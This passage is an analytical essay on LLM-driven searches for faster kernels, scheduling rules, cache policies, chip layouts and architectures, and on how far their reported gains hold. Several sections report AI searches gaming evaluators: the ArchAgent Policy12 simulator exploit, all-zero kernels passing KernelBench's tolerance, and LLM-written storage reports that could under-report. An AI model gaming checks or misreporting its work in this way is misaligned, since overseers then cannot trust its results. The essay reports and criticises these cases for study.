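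The evaluator compared each candidate's outputs with those of the original code on random inputs. After the search, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Checking only the final version kept the search practical, because the experts didn't have to examine every candidate. The kernel became 32% faster and the surrounding code 15% faster, which speeds up running a finished model but not training it.

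The random tests could not have replaced the experts. Two 128 × 128 matrices of 16-bit numbers contain 524,288 bits, so there are 2^524,288 possible inputs. A thousand random tests will almost certainly expose an error that affects one input in a hundred but will probably miss one that affects one in a million.

Random inputs also tend to leave out the extreme values that cause errors. Attention converts scores into weights by calculating *e*^*x* for each score *x* and dividing by the sum of these terms. Kernels normally subtract the largest score from every *x* first. This doesn't change the weights, so a search could delete the step to save time. But in 32-bit arithmetic *e*^*x* becomes too large to represent once *x* passes about 88, so the faster kernel would pass every test with moderate scores but fail in use when a score exceeded that limit.

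Numerical tests also need a tolerance, because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. KernelBench is a benchmark in which LLMs try to write faster replacements for code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Its tolerance is an absolute error of 0.01, so if the correct outputs are all around 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass.

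*KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, which requires 99% of the outputs to be within 1% of the correct value. Of 229 kernels published by the developers of an earlier system, the AI CUDA Engineer, 53 failed the paper's tests. The 99% rule doesn't limit the errors in the remaining 1% of outputs, but the paper also proposes comparing the overall direction of the output with the correct one, which would reveal very large errors. Passing both tests would still not prove that two kernels are equivalent.

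### Expert kernels and easier baselines

The headline gains from four kernel searches published in 2026 range from 3.5% to 270% and depend heavily on the baseline each group used.

*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) replaced the fixed cycle of sampling a parent program and requesting an edit with a coding agent powered by Claude Opus 4.6. The agent could consult all earlier versions and the chip's documentation, and run the evaluator whenever it chose. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to maintain a tree of ideas, each with an estimate of how promising it was. It tries several times to implement an idea before moving on, so one programming mistake does not rule out a good idea.

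KernelFoundry, from Intel, sorts candidate kernels by how they use memory, structure the algorithm and coordinate parallel work, and keeps the best in each category. *Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the edits that brought the largest gains in earlier searches, then used it to propose edits in new ones.

| System | Hardware | Baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
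| AVO | NVIDIA B200 | cuDNN and FlashAttention-4, expert attention kernels | up to 3.5% and 10.5% faster |
| K-Search | NVIDIA H100 and B200 | OpenEvolve, another search system | 2.10 times the average score |
| KernelFoundry | Intel Arc GPUs | PyTorch's default mode | 2.32 times as fast on average |
| Kernel-Smith | NVIDIA GPUs | PyTorch's default mode | average speed-up score of 3.70 |

PyTorch's default mode is a fairly easy baseline to beat because it typically runs a separate kernel for each operation and writes the result to slow memory before the next operation reads it back. A search can avoid these transfers by merging several operations into one kernel. The speedup is useful, but it doesn't show that the new kernel is better than one an expert would write.

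Wiedemann and colleagues also compared KernelFoundry with oneDNN, a library of highly optimised kernels. KernelFoundry was faster on three of five operations, by up to 1.79 times, though it had a starting program or a human suggestion for two of them. Its matrix multiplication ran at 0.35 times the speed of oneDNN's. A few very large gains raise KernelFoundry's average speed-up over PyTorch. The geometric mean, which gives them less weight, is a 1.38-times speed-up, and 29% of the tasks had no speed-up.

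Kernel-Smith's results have a similar spread. Its average score is 3.70 overall but 1.02 on the hardest tasks, with any kernel slower than PyTorch counted as zero. When Du and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the same search loop, it scored lower overall, at 3.33, but higher on the hardest tasks, at 2.02. Training a model for this kind of search seems to have helped most where large gains were already available.

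Cao and colleagues scored kernels on a scale where 100 means as fast as FlashInfer, a library of expert kernels for running language models. K-Search averaged 56 over four kernels, little more than half the experts' speed but roughly double the 27 of its rival OpenEvolve. Its largest reported gain over OpenEvolve, 14.3 times, was on a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few specialised parts of the network. K-Search scored 44 on that kernel and OpenEvolve scored 3.

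In one public competition to speed up an operation used in predicting protein structures, K-Search's kernel took 1,030 microseconds, compared with 1,074 for the leading entry. However, the competition had closed, so Cao and colleagues timed their kernel on their own machines, which makes the 4% lead uncertain.

AVO was tested against the strongest baselines, NVIDIA's cuDNN and the open-source FlashAttention-4, which experts had spent months tuning for the same chip. The agent worked for seven days without human help, explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. On causal attention, in which each word can draw only on earlier words, it beat cuDNN by 0.4% to 3.5% and FlashAttention-4 by 5.0% to 10.5%. On non-causal attention, it beat cuDNN by about 2% on long texts, but the difference on short texts was within measurement noise.

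The edits behind these gains required detailed knowledge of the chip. An attention kernel processes a text in blocks and must rescale its running total whenever a new largest score appears. Version 19 checked whether rescaling was necessary and skipped it if not. In version 20, the agent removed the check on blocks where no words are ignored, so the kernel always rescales there, multiplying by 1 if the largest score has not changed. This takes more arithmetic but lets the chip's parallel threads continue without waiting for one another. The change made non-causal attention 8.1% faster and causal attention 1.6% faster.

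Another edit took some of the chip's fastest storage from a group of threads that had plenty and gave it to two groups that had less, one of which had been spilling values into slower memory. This sped up non-causal attention by a further 2.1%.

Chen and colleagues also ran AVO on three of K-Search's tasks, with an average limit of about 11 hours per task. AVO's kernels were about 31% faster than K-Search's. They beat the FlashInfer reference on 60% of the test cases for one kernel but on only 10.5% for another. Automated search can therefore beat expert kernels, but not reliably.

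### How far a measured speed-up holds

A speedup of a few per cent means little unless the timings are consistent. Timings vary most on small inputs, where launching the kernel may take up much of the measured time. Du and colleagues point out that this noise has lasting harmful effects in an evolutionary search, because a kernel that survives through a lucky timing becomes the parent of later ones.

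Kernel-Smith's evaluator first runs each kernel without timing it, so that start-up delays don't affect the measurements. It then times several runs, discards the outliers and averages the rest. Discarding outliers also protects the search from timer failures. The evaluator also uses CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays them together, which makes launch times more regular. These measures kept the variation in measured times within 1%.

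KernelFoundry's evaluator first times a kernel roughly, then sets the number of runs so that the main measurement lasts at least a second. It also runs very fast kernels several times before the CPU waits for the GPU to finish, because the wait can otherwise take up much of the measured time.

A 1% variation in timing would hide AVO's smallest gain of 0.4%, though it hardly matters for a kernel that doubles the speed. Chen and colleagues averaged ten runs of each experiment, but the gain still depends on which cuDNN timings they compare with. AVO's lead on causal attention was 0.4% to 3.5% against their own timings and 3.6% to 7.5% against those published by the developers of FlashAttention-4. They say that drivers, temperature and clock speed can cause such differences. Averaging more runs on one machine would not remove these differences, so the comparison with their own timings, made on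 a single machine, is more reliable.

AVO's main results also come from the same eight settings that guided its search. For a broader test, Chen and colleagues timed the attention kernel on 80 combinations of text length, batch size and type of attention, including those eight. It beat cuDNN in 68 combinations and FlashAttention-4 in 74. Averaged over all 80, it was 10% faster than cuDNN and 3% faster than FlashAttention-4. The lead over cuDNN exceeded 20% for very long texts in batches of four or more. These results are good evidence that the search had not merely fitted the kernel to those eight settings.

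K-Search's results show how an average can hide such a weakness. Its kernel for one type of attention divides a long text among many groups of threads, which helps with large batches. On some workloads with a single text, the time needed to coordinate the groups made the kernel slower than those from OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

A speed-up may not carry over to another chip either. On 20 basic KernelBench tasks, the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels averaged 1.42 times PyTorch's speed on an NVIDIA H100. When Wiedemann and colleagues ran them on an older NVIDIA A6000, the average was 1.01 times. They also used KernelFoundry to tune kernels separately for two Intel GPUs, then ran each set on the other GPU. On each GPU, 70% of the kernels tuned for it were faster than their counterparts tuned for the other. A company that changes its chips may therefore have to repeat the search, though it can reuse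 the evaluator.

### From one kernel to a whole system

Even when a kernel's speed-up holds in use, the kernel's share of the total time limits how much time it saves. Du and colleagues had two of Kernel-Smith's kernels accepted into SGLang and LMDeploy, two programs for running language models. Wiedemann and colleagues used KernelFoundry on the step in a small Llama 3 model that encodes the position of each word. The last column of the table is an estimate from Amdahl's law, calculated as for the Gemini kernel.

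| Part improved | Speed-up of the part | Effect on the whole | Implied share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini training | 1.23 times | 1% less training time | about 5% |
| Preparation step in SGLang | 4.78 times | about 0.5% less delay on average | about 0.7% |
| Choice of experts in LMDeploy | 1.36 times | 1.85–3.0% more output | about 7–11% |
| Position encoding in Llama 3 | 7.9 times | 8% less time per pass through the model | about 9% |

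The shares are approximate because the developers did not always time the part and the whole under the same conditions. The SGLang gains are small, but the new version was faster in 23 of 24 settings, which would be unlikely if the gains were only noise. The part with the second-largest speed-up produced the smallest overall benefit. A search aimed at AI development may therefore gain more from finding out which parts take the most time than from further editing a kernel that is already fast.

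### Anthropic's training-code task

A search that can edit a whole training program does not have this limit, because it can work on every slow part. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives each new model a task of this kind. According to *The Research Loop*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

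If the starting code was the same, Mythos Preview's version ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. This is strong evidence that Claude models have become better at improving code that can be tested automatically. *The Research Loop* overstates the result when it says that the task involves original research, because Claude is given a working program, a fixed goal and a score, all of which researchers often have to produce themselves.

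The starting code must have been very inefficient for its purpose. By Amdahl's law, a 52-fold speed-up requires that the parts Claude improved or removed took at least 98% of the original time. One person could make the program four times as fast in a day's work, which also suggests that there was a lot to gain. By contrast, NVIDIA's agent spent a week on expertly tuned attention kernels and gained a few per cent.

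A company's main training run is probably closer to those tuned kernels, because its engineers have good reason to remove expensive delays before the run starts. If the chips in a large run already spend 40% of their time on necessary arithmetic, a search that eliminated every other delay would make the run at most 2.5 times as fast. Any further speedup would require a change that let the model learn as much from less arithmetic, and timing the run would not show whether the model had learned as much.

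## Data-centre scheduling and chip design, where a simulator stands in for the machine

A search can time thousands of kernels because each trial takes seconds and a bad kernel does no harm. A scheduling rule tested on a live data centre would have to place real jobs for hours or days, and a bad rule would delay them. The mix of jobs also changes, so a rule tried on a quiet Sunday would look better than an equally good rule tried on a busy Monday. Testing chip designs on finished chips is even less practical, because a company would have to manufacture each candidate before measuring it.

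A simulator lets a search test every candidate on the same recorded work. It only has to reproduce the features of the real machine that determine which candidate is better. If it makes every job seem 10% slower, the ranking stays the same, but leaving out a delay that affects only some candidates can change the ranking. A scheduling simulator therefore needs realistic job sizes, machine capacities and arrival times. A processor simulator needs realistic memory delays, and it must also reject designs that give wrong results or need too much circuitry.

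### Stranded resources in Google's data centres

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half its CPU cores are free, no other job can use those cores, which engineers call stranded. Novikov and colleagues treated this as a packing problem in which each machine has limited CPU and memory, and each job uses some of both. The scheduler has to place jobs as they arrive, without knowing what will come next.

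An early version of AlphaEvolve searched for a function that scores each machine for a given job. Let *c* be the CPU that the job needs divided by the CPU that the machine has free, and let *m* be the same fraction for memory. The function it found is

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also takes other objectives into account. Suppose that a job needs 4 cores and 8 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it:

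| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 8 cores, 16 GB | 5 cores, 40 GB |
| *c* | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| *m* | 8/16 = 0.5 | 8/40 = 0.2 |
| Score | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 | −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25 |
| Free after the job | 4 cores, 8 GB | 1 core, 32 GB |

The job goes to machine A, which still has useful amounts of both cores and memory afterwards. On machine B, the job would have left 32 GB of memory but only one core, so much of that memory would probably have been stranded.

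The sum *c* + *m* is 1 on both machines, so the difference comes from the two ratios. The ratios add up to 2, their minimum, when the job takes the same fraction of both resources, and their total grows without limit as the fractions diverge. The sum *c* + *m* gives emptier machines a better score, but it can never exceed 2, because a job cannot take more than what is free. A third machine with 40 cores and 80 GB free would score −2.2 and beat machine A. Preferring emptier machines is not an obvious choice, since a common packing rule is to fill the fullest suitable container first. The function suits Google's jobs and machines, and another company's data centres might need a different one.

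During the search, the evaluator simulated each candidate rule on historical snapshots of jobs and capacity from across Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning rule on more recent jobs and capacity that were not used in the search. This is a stricter test than holding out part of the old data, because it also shows whether the rule still works when people run different jobs.

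The new function did better than the one in use, and Google installed it on all its machines. It keeps 0.7% of computing capacity from being stranded, which would equal 700 machines in a fleet of 100,000 identical ones. Novikov and colleagues say that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, which is the best evidence that the simulator included what mattered. They do not publish the simulator's forecast or a margin of error for the 0.7%.

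Borg first finds the available machines that can run the job, and the function only ranks those, so no candidate function could make an invalid assignment. A bad function can waste capacity, but it can't put a job on a machine with too little memory. Like the search for tile sizes, this search therefore needed no separate check for correctness.

Google also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the choice. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's function because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

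### A circuit in Google's AI chip

Verilog code describes which values a circuit stores and what it calculates from them at each tick of the clock. Synthesis tools translate this code into logic gates. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. They aimed to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption.

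The final proposal also had to pass verification that the smaller circuit still did the same calculation as the original. When the inputs are short, a computer can test every combination, since two 8-bit inputs have only 65,536. Two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion, which is too many to test, so engineers need a proof that the old and new circuits are equivalent.

AlphaEvolve's rewrite removed unnecessary bits, and the TPU's designers confirmed that it was correct. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, for example, would have unnecessary bits if it reserved twelve for the sum. The sum never needs more than nine, so the other three would always be zero.

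Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis tools found the same saving, so a search that measured area after synthesis would not have scored this edit as an improvement. The result shows only that an LLM can make a valid edit to a circuit that experts had already heavily optimised. The white paper gives no figures for the area or power saved.

Google made stronger claims a year later. In a May 2026 company announcement, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says in the announcement that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it in the next TPUs. Novikov and colleagues do not give the area, power or time saved, or say whether synthesis tools would have found the same improvement. They also claim that AlphaEvolve took two days to find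 better cache replacement policies, a task that had previously taken people months, but they give no performance figures for these policies and do not say that any chip uses them.

### Searching for processor designs in simulation

The cache claim probably refers to research that Google published in detail. A processor keeps data it may soon need again in a small, fast memory called a cache. When the cache is full, a replacement policy determines what to discard. A simple policy discards whatever the processor used least recently. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) connected AlphaEvolve to ChampSim, a simulator used in processor-design competitions, to search for better policies. ChampSim replays recordings of programs, called traces, and the evaluator scored each policy by how many instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle.

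A full simulation of a billion instructions can take more than 12 hours, and simulations with four processor cores often take two to four days. When searching for the first policy, Gupta and colleagues therefore used at most 100 million instructions from each trace, then tested the final design on the full billion. They found that good results on short runs did not always hold on longer ones.

After 18 days, the search produced Policy31, which made a simulated processor 0.9% faster than Mockingjay, the best earlier policy, on a standard set of programs. One of its additions counts the uses of each block of data, up to three, and makes frequently used blocks harder to discard. The gain is small, but the winners of earlier competitions typically improved on their predecessors by only 1% to 3%.

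On traces from Google's data centres, a policy that took two days to find beat the best earlier policy by 5.3%. There was more to gain here because existing policies were poorly suited to this work. One of them, Mockingjay, was 9.5% slower than simply discarding the least recently used data. In both cases, the final test used longer runs of the same programs as the search, so it doesn't show how the policies would perform on other programs.

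An earlier candidate, Policy12, appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, but the gain came from a fault in the simulator. A processor must eventually save every value that a program writes. ChampSim does not support writes that skip the last level of the cache, and compiling it to run fast removes its only check against them. Policy12 made writes skip that level, and the simulator then lost them. This freed space in the cache and reduced traffic to memory, so the processor seemed faster.

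Comparing the program's output with the correct answer would have exposed the fault, but ChampSim only replays recorded instructions and does not calculate an answer. Gupta and colleagues recommend simulators that are closer to the real circuit, to leave fewer such faults to exploit. A commentator in Computer Architecture Today, a blog on processor research, points out that the same process had produced both this false result and a genuine new mechanism in Policy31.

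### Hardware budgets and unseen programs

A search can also raise its score by using more hardware than a real chip could spare. The rules for Policy31 allowed 48 KB of storage. Gupta and colleagues put this limit in the prompt, but the LLMs sometimes failed to follow instructions, so people had to check the final designs.

Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent v2*, moved the storage check into the search loop. They worked on prefetchers, which guess what data a program will need and load it into the cache in advance. Each candidate included a function that reported how much storage it used, and the evaluator rejected any candidate over the limit. The LLM wrote this function, so the function could have under-reported storage. The prompt told the LLM to report honestly, other LLMs reviewed the code, and people checked the final design by hand.

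The search started from the baseline design of a 2026 prefetching competition and took about two months. Its first stage evaluated more than 12,000 candidates, about half of which brought no improvement. On the competition's held-out workloads, the final design was 0.3% faster overall than the winning human design, BertiGO. It was about 2% faster on a single core with limited memory bandwidth, but about 1.5% slower when four cores shared the memory.

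Gonzalez and colleagues simulated four cores only in the last stage because doing so was very slow. In earlier stages, they used a single core with limited bandwidth as a proxy, since four cores have to share bandwidth, and gave it double weight. The final design beat BertiGO on the proxy but lost to it on four cores.

*Agentic Architect*, a similar system from Carnegie Mellon University (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026), adds estimates of area and power. The search ran on OpenEvolve with Claude Opus 5, and in the main experiments it rejected any design that needed over 30% more area or power than its starting point. Without such limits, a search can improve performance just by adding memory. The area and power estimates depend on the LLM correctly listing the storage in its design.

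Kypriotis and colleagues used 58 traces to search for cache policies and held out 155, including every trace from Google's data centres. They ran one search from Mockingjay and another from the simple least-recently-used rule. The table shows the single-core speed of each policy relative to that rule:

| Policy | Traces used in the search | Held-out traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mockingjay | 1.059 | 1.017 |
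| Evolved from Mockingjay | 1.060 | 1.024 |
| Evolved from least recently used | 1.049 | 1.040 |

The policy that did worst on the search traces did best on the held-out ones, so choosing by search score would have meant choosing the wrong policy. Much of the reversal comes from the Google traces, on which Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than the simple rule, while the policy evolved from that rule was only 1.3% slower. Kypriotis and colleagues had forbidden this search from using Mockingjay's central idea, predicting when the processor will next need each block, because earlier searches kept returning to it.

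The best evolved prefetchers stayed ahead on the held-out traces, and their lead over the strongest human designs grew. The branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will go at each decision, went from a 0.12% lead over a human design of similar size on the search traces to a 0.7% deficit on the held-out ones. Such a small lead on the search traces is therefore weak evidence of a better design.

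All these gains come from simulations of general-purpose processors, not AI chips. ChampSim also does not estimate how fast a real circuit could run. A complicated policy might force the designers to slow the clock by 1%, which would cancel a gain like Policy31's.

### The dispute over chip floorplans

A chip's floorplan determines where its large blocks, such as memory arrays, go. Designers learn how good a floorplan is only after software places the much smaller components around these blocks and routes the wires between them. In 2021 a Google team led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini published a method in *Nature* that uses a proxy for the floorplan's quality instead of waiting for these steps. The method, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning rather than an LLM that edits code. A neural network places the blocks one at a time and learns from a reward for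 the finished layout.

The reward is based on a proxy cost, with lower costs giving higher rewards. The proxy combines an estimate of wire length, how densely the components are packed, and how congested the wiring will be. Designers want a chip that is fast, small and efficient, but the proxy does not directly measure whether signals will arrive in time.

The method is worth using only if it finds lower proxy costs than simpler searches and those lower costs lead to better chips. Critics have disputed both. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) concluded in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised, that human experts and simulated annealing both did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing is an older method that makes random changes to a layout, keeping those that lower the cost and occasionally one that raises it. The paper also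 claimed that the proxy cost was a poor guide to the quality of the final chip.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics had not run the method as published. They said the critics had skipped AlphaChip's initial training on other chips, used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and tested on older types of chip. They also called the critics' study of the proxy flawed. *Nature* investigated the criticisms and in September 2024 published an addendum to the original paper, which Goldie and colleagues describe as upholding their work.

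Goldie and colleagues' other main evidence is that Google uses the layouts in its chips, with 10 in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in Trillium, the one after that. Google has good reason not to put inferior layouts in such expensive chips, so this is evidence that a low proxy cost can lead to a good chip, but it doesn't show that annealing would have done worse on the same blocks. They also describe a blind internal comparison with two commercial tools in 2020, in which AlphaChip won 13 to 4 against one and 15 to 1 against the other, with a few ties. Outsiders cannot check the result because the tools' licences forbid public comparisons.

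Cheng and colleagues revised their study to meet most of these objections. They used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, raised the number of collecting programs to 256, doubled the length of training and added more modern chip designs. They also used a commercial tool to route the wires and then measure speed, power and area. In their tests, annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip, with far less computing. They add that the *Nature* paper showed that pre-training improved the running time and the proxy cost, but did not show that it improved the final measurements of the chip.

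The dispute is unresolved. The *Nature* paper has not been retracted, but according to Cheng and colleagues, its data and code were still not fully available in November 2025. Their revised study is the stronger evidence on public designs, and it favours annealing. Nobody outside Google can run the same comparison on the TPU blocks where Google claims its best results. A team that relies on a proxy like this could test it by fully routing a small random sample of layouts and checking whether the proxy ranks them in the same order.

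### From a finished design to a working chip

Even a verified improvement to a chip has to wait for manufacturing. Tape-out is the point at which engineers send a finished design to the factory. Goldie and colleagues date the tape-outs of the three TPUs with AlphaChip layouts to August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. These dates are 13 months apart, so an improvement that just missed one would have had to wait about a year for the next.

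Trillium, the last of the three, was still Google's newest public TPU in November 2024, 25 months after its tape-out. Any improvement Google found to the TPU's design in that time had yet to reach a publicly available chip. The 25 months include testing, installation and any time Trillium had already spent in use, as well as manufacturing, but delays on this scale still limit how quickly a better chip can help to design its successor. The scheduling function avoided this wait because Google could install it on machines it already owned.

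## Architectures and training recipes, where each test is a training run

Engineers can time a kernel in seconds and simulate a cache policy in days, but to measure the value of a new optimiser they have to train a model with it. The optimiser's code may run fast and work as intended, yet still produce a worse model. Results from a partial run can be misleading. Most training recipes include a learning schedule, which controls how much each step changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. A schedule that shrinks these changes early often looks better halfway through, because smaller steps let the model settle, but it can finish behind a schedule that keeps them large for longer.

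Even a finished run can mislead if the model is small. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the log of an open-source project in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trains small language models, reports that the project's original batch size of half a million tokens suited a model with 12 layers, but a model with 26 layers did better with a million. Batch size is the amount of text that a model reads between updates, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Karpathy then replaced the fixed batch size with a formula that calculates it from the number of layers.

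### More trials or larger ones

Suppose a laboratory's budget for tests equals the cost of one full training run. It could spend everything on one candidate at full size, which would give an accurate score but nothing to choose from. Smaller runs would let it compare many candidates, each with a less reliable score. The noisy-selection formula shows how these effects balance. Let ρ be the correlation between scores in small runs and results at full scale, so that ρ = σq/√(σq² + σe²) in the earlier notation. The formula then becomes

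expected true gain of the winner = *m*(*N*) · ρ · σq.

The table gives the gain in units of σq, the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains:

| Tests | Computing per test | Assumed correlation | *m*(*N*) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% of a full run | 0.5 | 3.24 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.8 | 2.51 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.95 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The correlations are assumed for illustration. With these values, the 100 medium-sized tests do better, but the 1,000 smallest tests would do better if their correlation were above 0.62. Because *m*(*N*) grows slowly, going from 100 tests to 1,000 helps only if the correlation falls by less than about 23%.

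The compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If both shrink by the same factor, a run with 1% of the compute trains a model a tenth of the size on a tenth of the text. At 0.1%, the model is about a thirtieth of the size.

A laboratory can also mix sizes, as in AlphaEvolve's cascade, and use larger runs to catch candidates that passed the small test by luck. The formula treats the tests as a single batch. In a loop that builds on earlier winners, small runs have another advantage because they finish sooner and leave time for more rounds.

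### Neural architecture search

Researchers automated the design of architectures long before LLMs could write the code. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning to train one neural network to propose architectures for others. Methods in this field, called neural architecture search, traditionally choose among options that people list in advance, such as the type of operation in each layer. Training every candidate separately takes a lot of computing, so some later methods train one large network, a supernet, that contains all the candidates as parts. Training a supernet for a standard image-recognition task can still take about ten days on one GPU, and the supernet can rank the candidates differently than separate training would.

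Other methods score an architecture without training it. *LLM-NAS* (Zhu, Zhang and Huang, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to propose image classifiers and predicted the accuracy of each from 13 quick calculations on the untrained network. Each calculation is unreliable on its own, so a statistical model combined all 13. The predicted and true accuracies had a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 means they rank the networks identically. The search took minutes, compared with days for supernet methods.

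The true accuracies came from a benchmark of 15,625 small architectures that other researchers had already trained on standard collections of small images. A statistical model of this kind also has to learn from networks whose accuracy is known, so the method avoids training only where someone else has done it. The 0.90 correlation is therefore little evidence about language models. The method may not even help much in choosing among the best image classifiers, because a predictor can get a high overall correlation by separating poor networks from decent ones. On one of the image collections, the best network that Zhu and colleagues found scored 94.37%, compared with 94.26% for an earlier LLM-driven search.

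With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 kept proposing a few familiar designs. So Zhu and colleagues divided the architectures into six groups by how many large filters they contained, and searched each group separately.

### ASI-ARCH and linear attention

Testing a language-model architecture requires real training runs. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system in which LLMs propose an architecture, write its code, repair failed runs and analyse the results to inform later proposals. The LLMs also draw on about 150 notes taken from research papers. The search targeted linear attention, in which doubling the length of a text only doubles the computation. In ordinary attention, a model compares every word with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the computation.

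The baseline was DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers. Each candidate's score was the average of three parts: its improvement in training loss (the model's error in predicting text), its improvement on benchmarks, and an LLM's opinion of the design. ASI-ARCH then tested the survivors at larger sizes:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Architectures tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
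| 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks |
| 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | all 5 beat DeltaNet on average |

The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The first stage used half of them, or between five and six hours per experiment.

The figure of 105 is less impressive than it sounds, because "state of the art" here refers to Xu and colleagues' own test at 340 million parameters, where each model was trained on only about three tokens per parameter. The most efficient ratio for nanochat's models was 10.5, according to the project's log. The number of record designs also grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments, but this would happen in any search that finds designs above a fixed threshold at a steady rate, even if the later designs were no better than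 the earlier ones. It is therefore weak support for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that more computing reliably brings more discoveries. Their finding that loss and benchmark scores among the best 50 candidates kept improving is better evidence of progress.

At 1.3 billion parameters, the best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points on average. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat it by 0.34. The average covers eight accuracy benchmarks that also guided the search and six that did not:

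| Model | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

The best design's lead over DeltaNet falls from 1.52 points on the eight familiar benchmarks to 0.25 on the six new ones. Xu and colleagues take the remaining gain as confirmation that the search did not overfit, but a drop this large suggests that selection inflated the result. The new benchmarks may also separate these models poorly, since Mamba2 loses its lead on them too, even though no search selected it on the familiar ones. Some of the new benchmarks are certainly coarse. QA4MRE scores move in steps of 0.83 points, as they would on a test of 120 questions, so two more correct answers there would raise the six-benchmark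 average by more than 0.25 points.

The published comparison gives one score per model and no margin of error, so it doesn't show how much of the lead is luck. Repeating the final training runs with new random seeds, which fix random choices such as the model's starting parameters, would show this. Xu and colleagues reran the search twice on a smaller budget, and the two reruns improved at much the same rate. This shows that the search is fairly repeatable, but it doesn't test whether the winning architecture would keep its lead if retrained.

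The comparison also doesn't account for speed. All models trained on the same 15 billion tokens, but the five new designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In the time the new designs took, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have erased a one-point lead. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a fairer test, in which architectures that need more compute get fewer training tokens. In this test, a team of 16 agents running on GPT-6 Astra searches for linear-attention designs at about 150 million parameters.

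Xu and colleagues compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose search, using the same LLM and 120 attempts for each. ASI-ARCH lowered the loss by 6.4% relative to DeltaNet, and OpenEvolve lowered it by 0.9%. This is partly because ASI-ARCH had many more candidates to choose from. About 45 of its attempts produced a usable architecture, against about 10 of OpenEvolve's, which is an advantage of its checks and debugging. However, the two searches may not have used the same amount of computing, because a failed attempt may use almost none.

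*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and learning algorithms. For architectures, it reports the same 0.34-point lead for Mamba2 and the same nearly threefold gain, so it appears to restate the earlier result rather than replicate it.

### Karpathy's agent and its rivals

In March 2026 Karpathy had an AI agent improve the code that trains a small language model, in a project called autoresearch. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied the changes to a larger model and cut its training time by 11%. The code was only 630 lines long, and the agent was improving a far simpler model than the one it ran on.

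According to the nanochat log, Karpathy took the changes the agent had made to a 12-layer model and applied them to a 24-layer model. The goal was to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, on a score that combines 22 tests. The training time needed fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and most of the saving came from training on about 8% less text.

Karpathy also repeated the runs. Seven identical runs of the earlier version scored between 0.251 and 0.268. Their average passed the target of 0.2565, but three runs missed it. Five runs of the agent's version averaged 0.269. If both versions vary equally from run to run, the difference between their averages is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The loss on held-out text barely changed, so Karpathy did not shorten the training further. The gain therefore appeared both in new random runs and in a larger model,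 though that model was still tiny by commercial standards.

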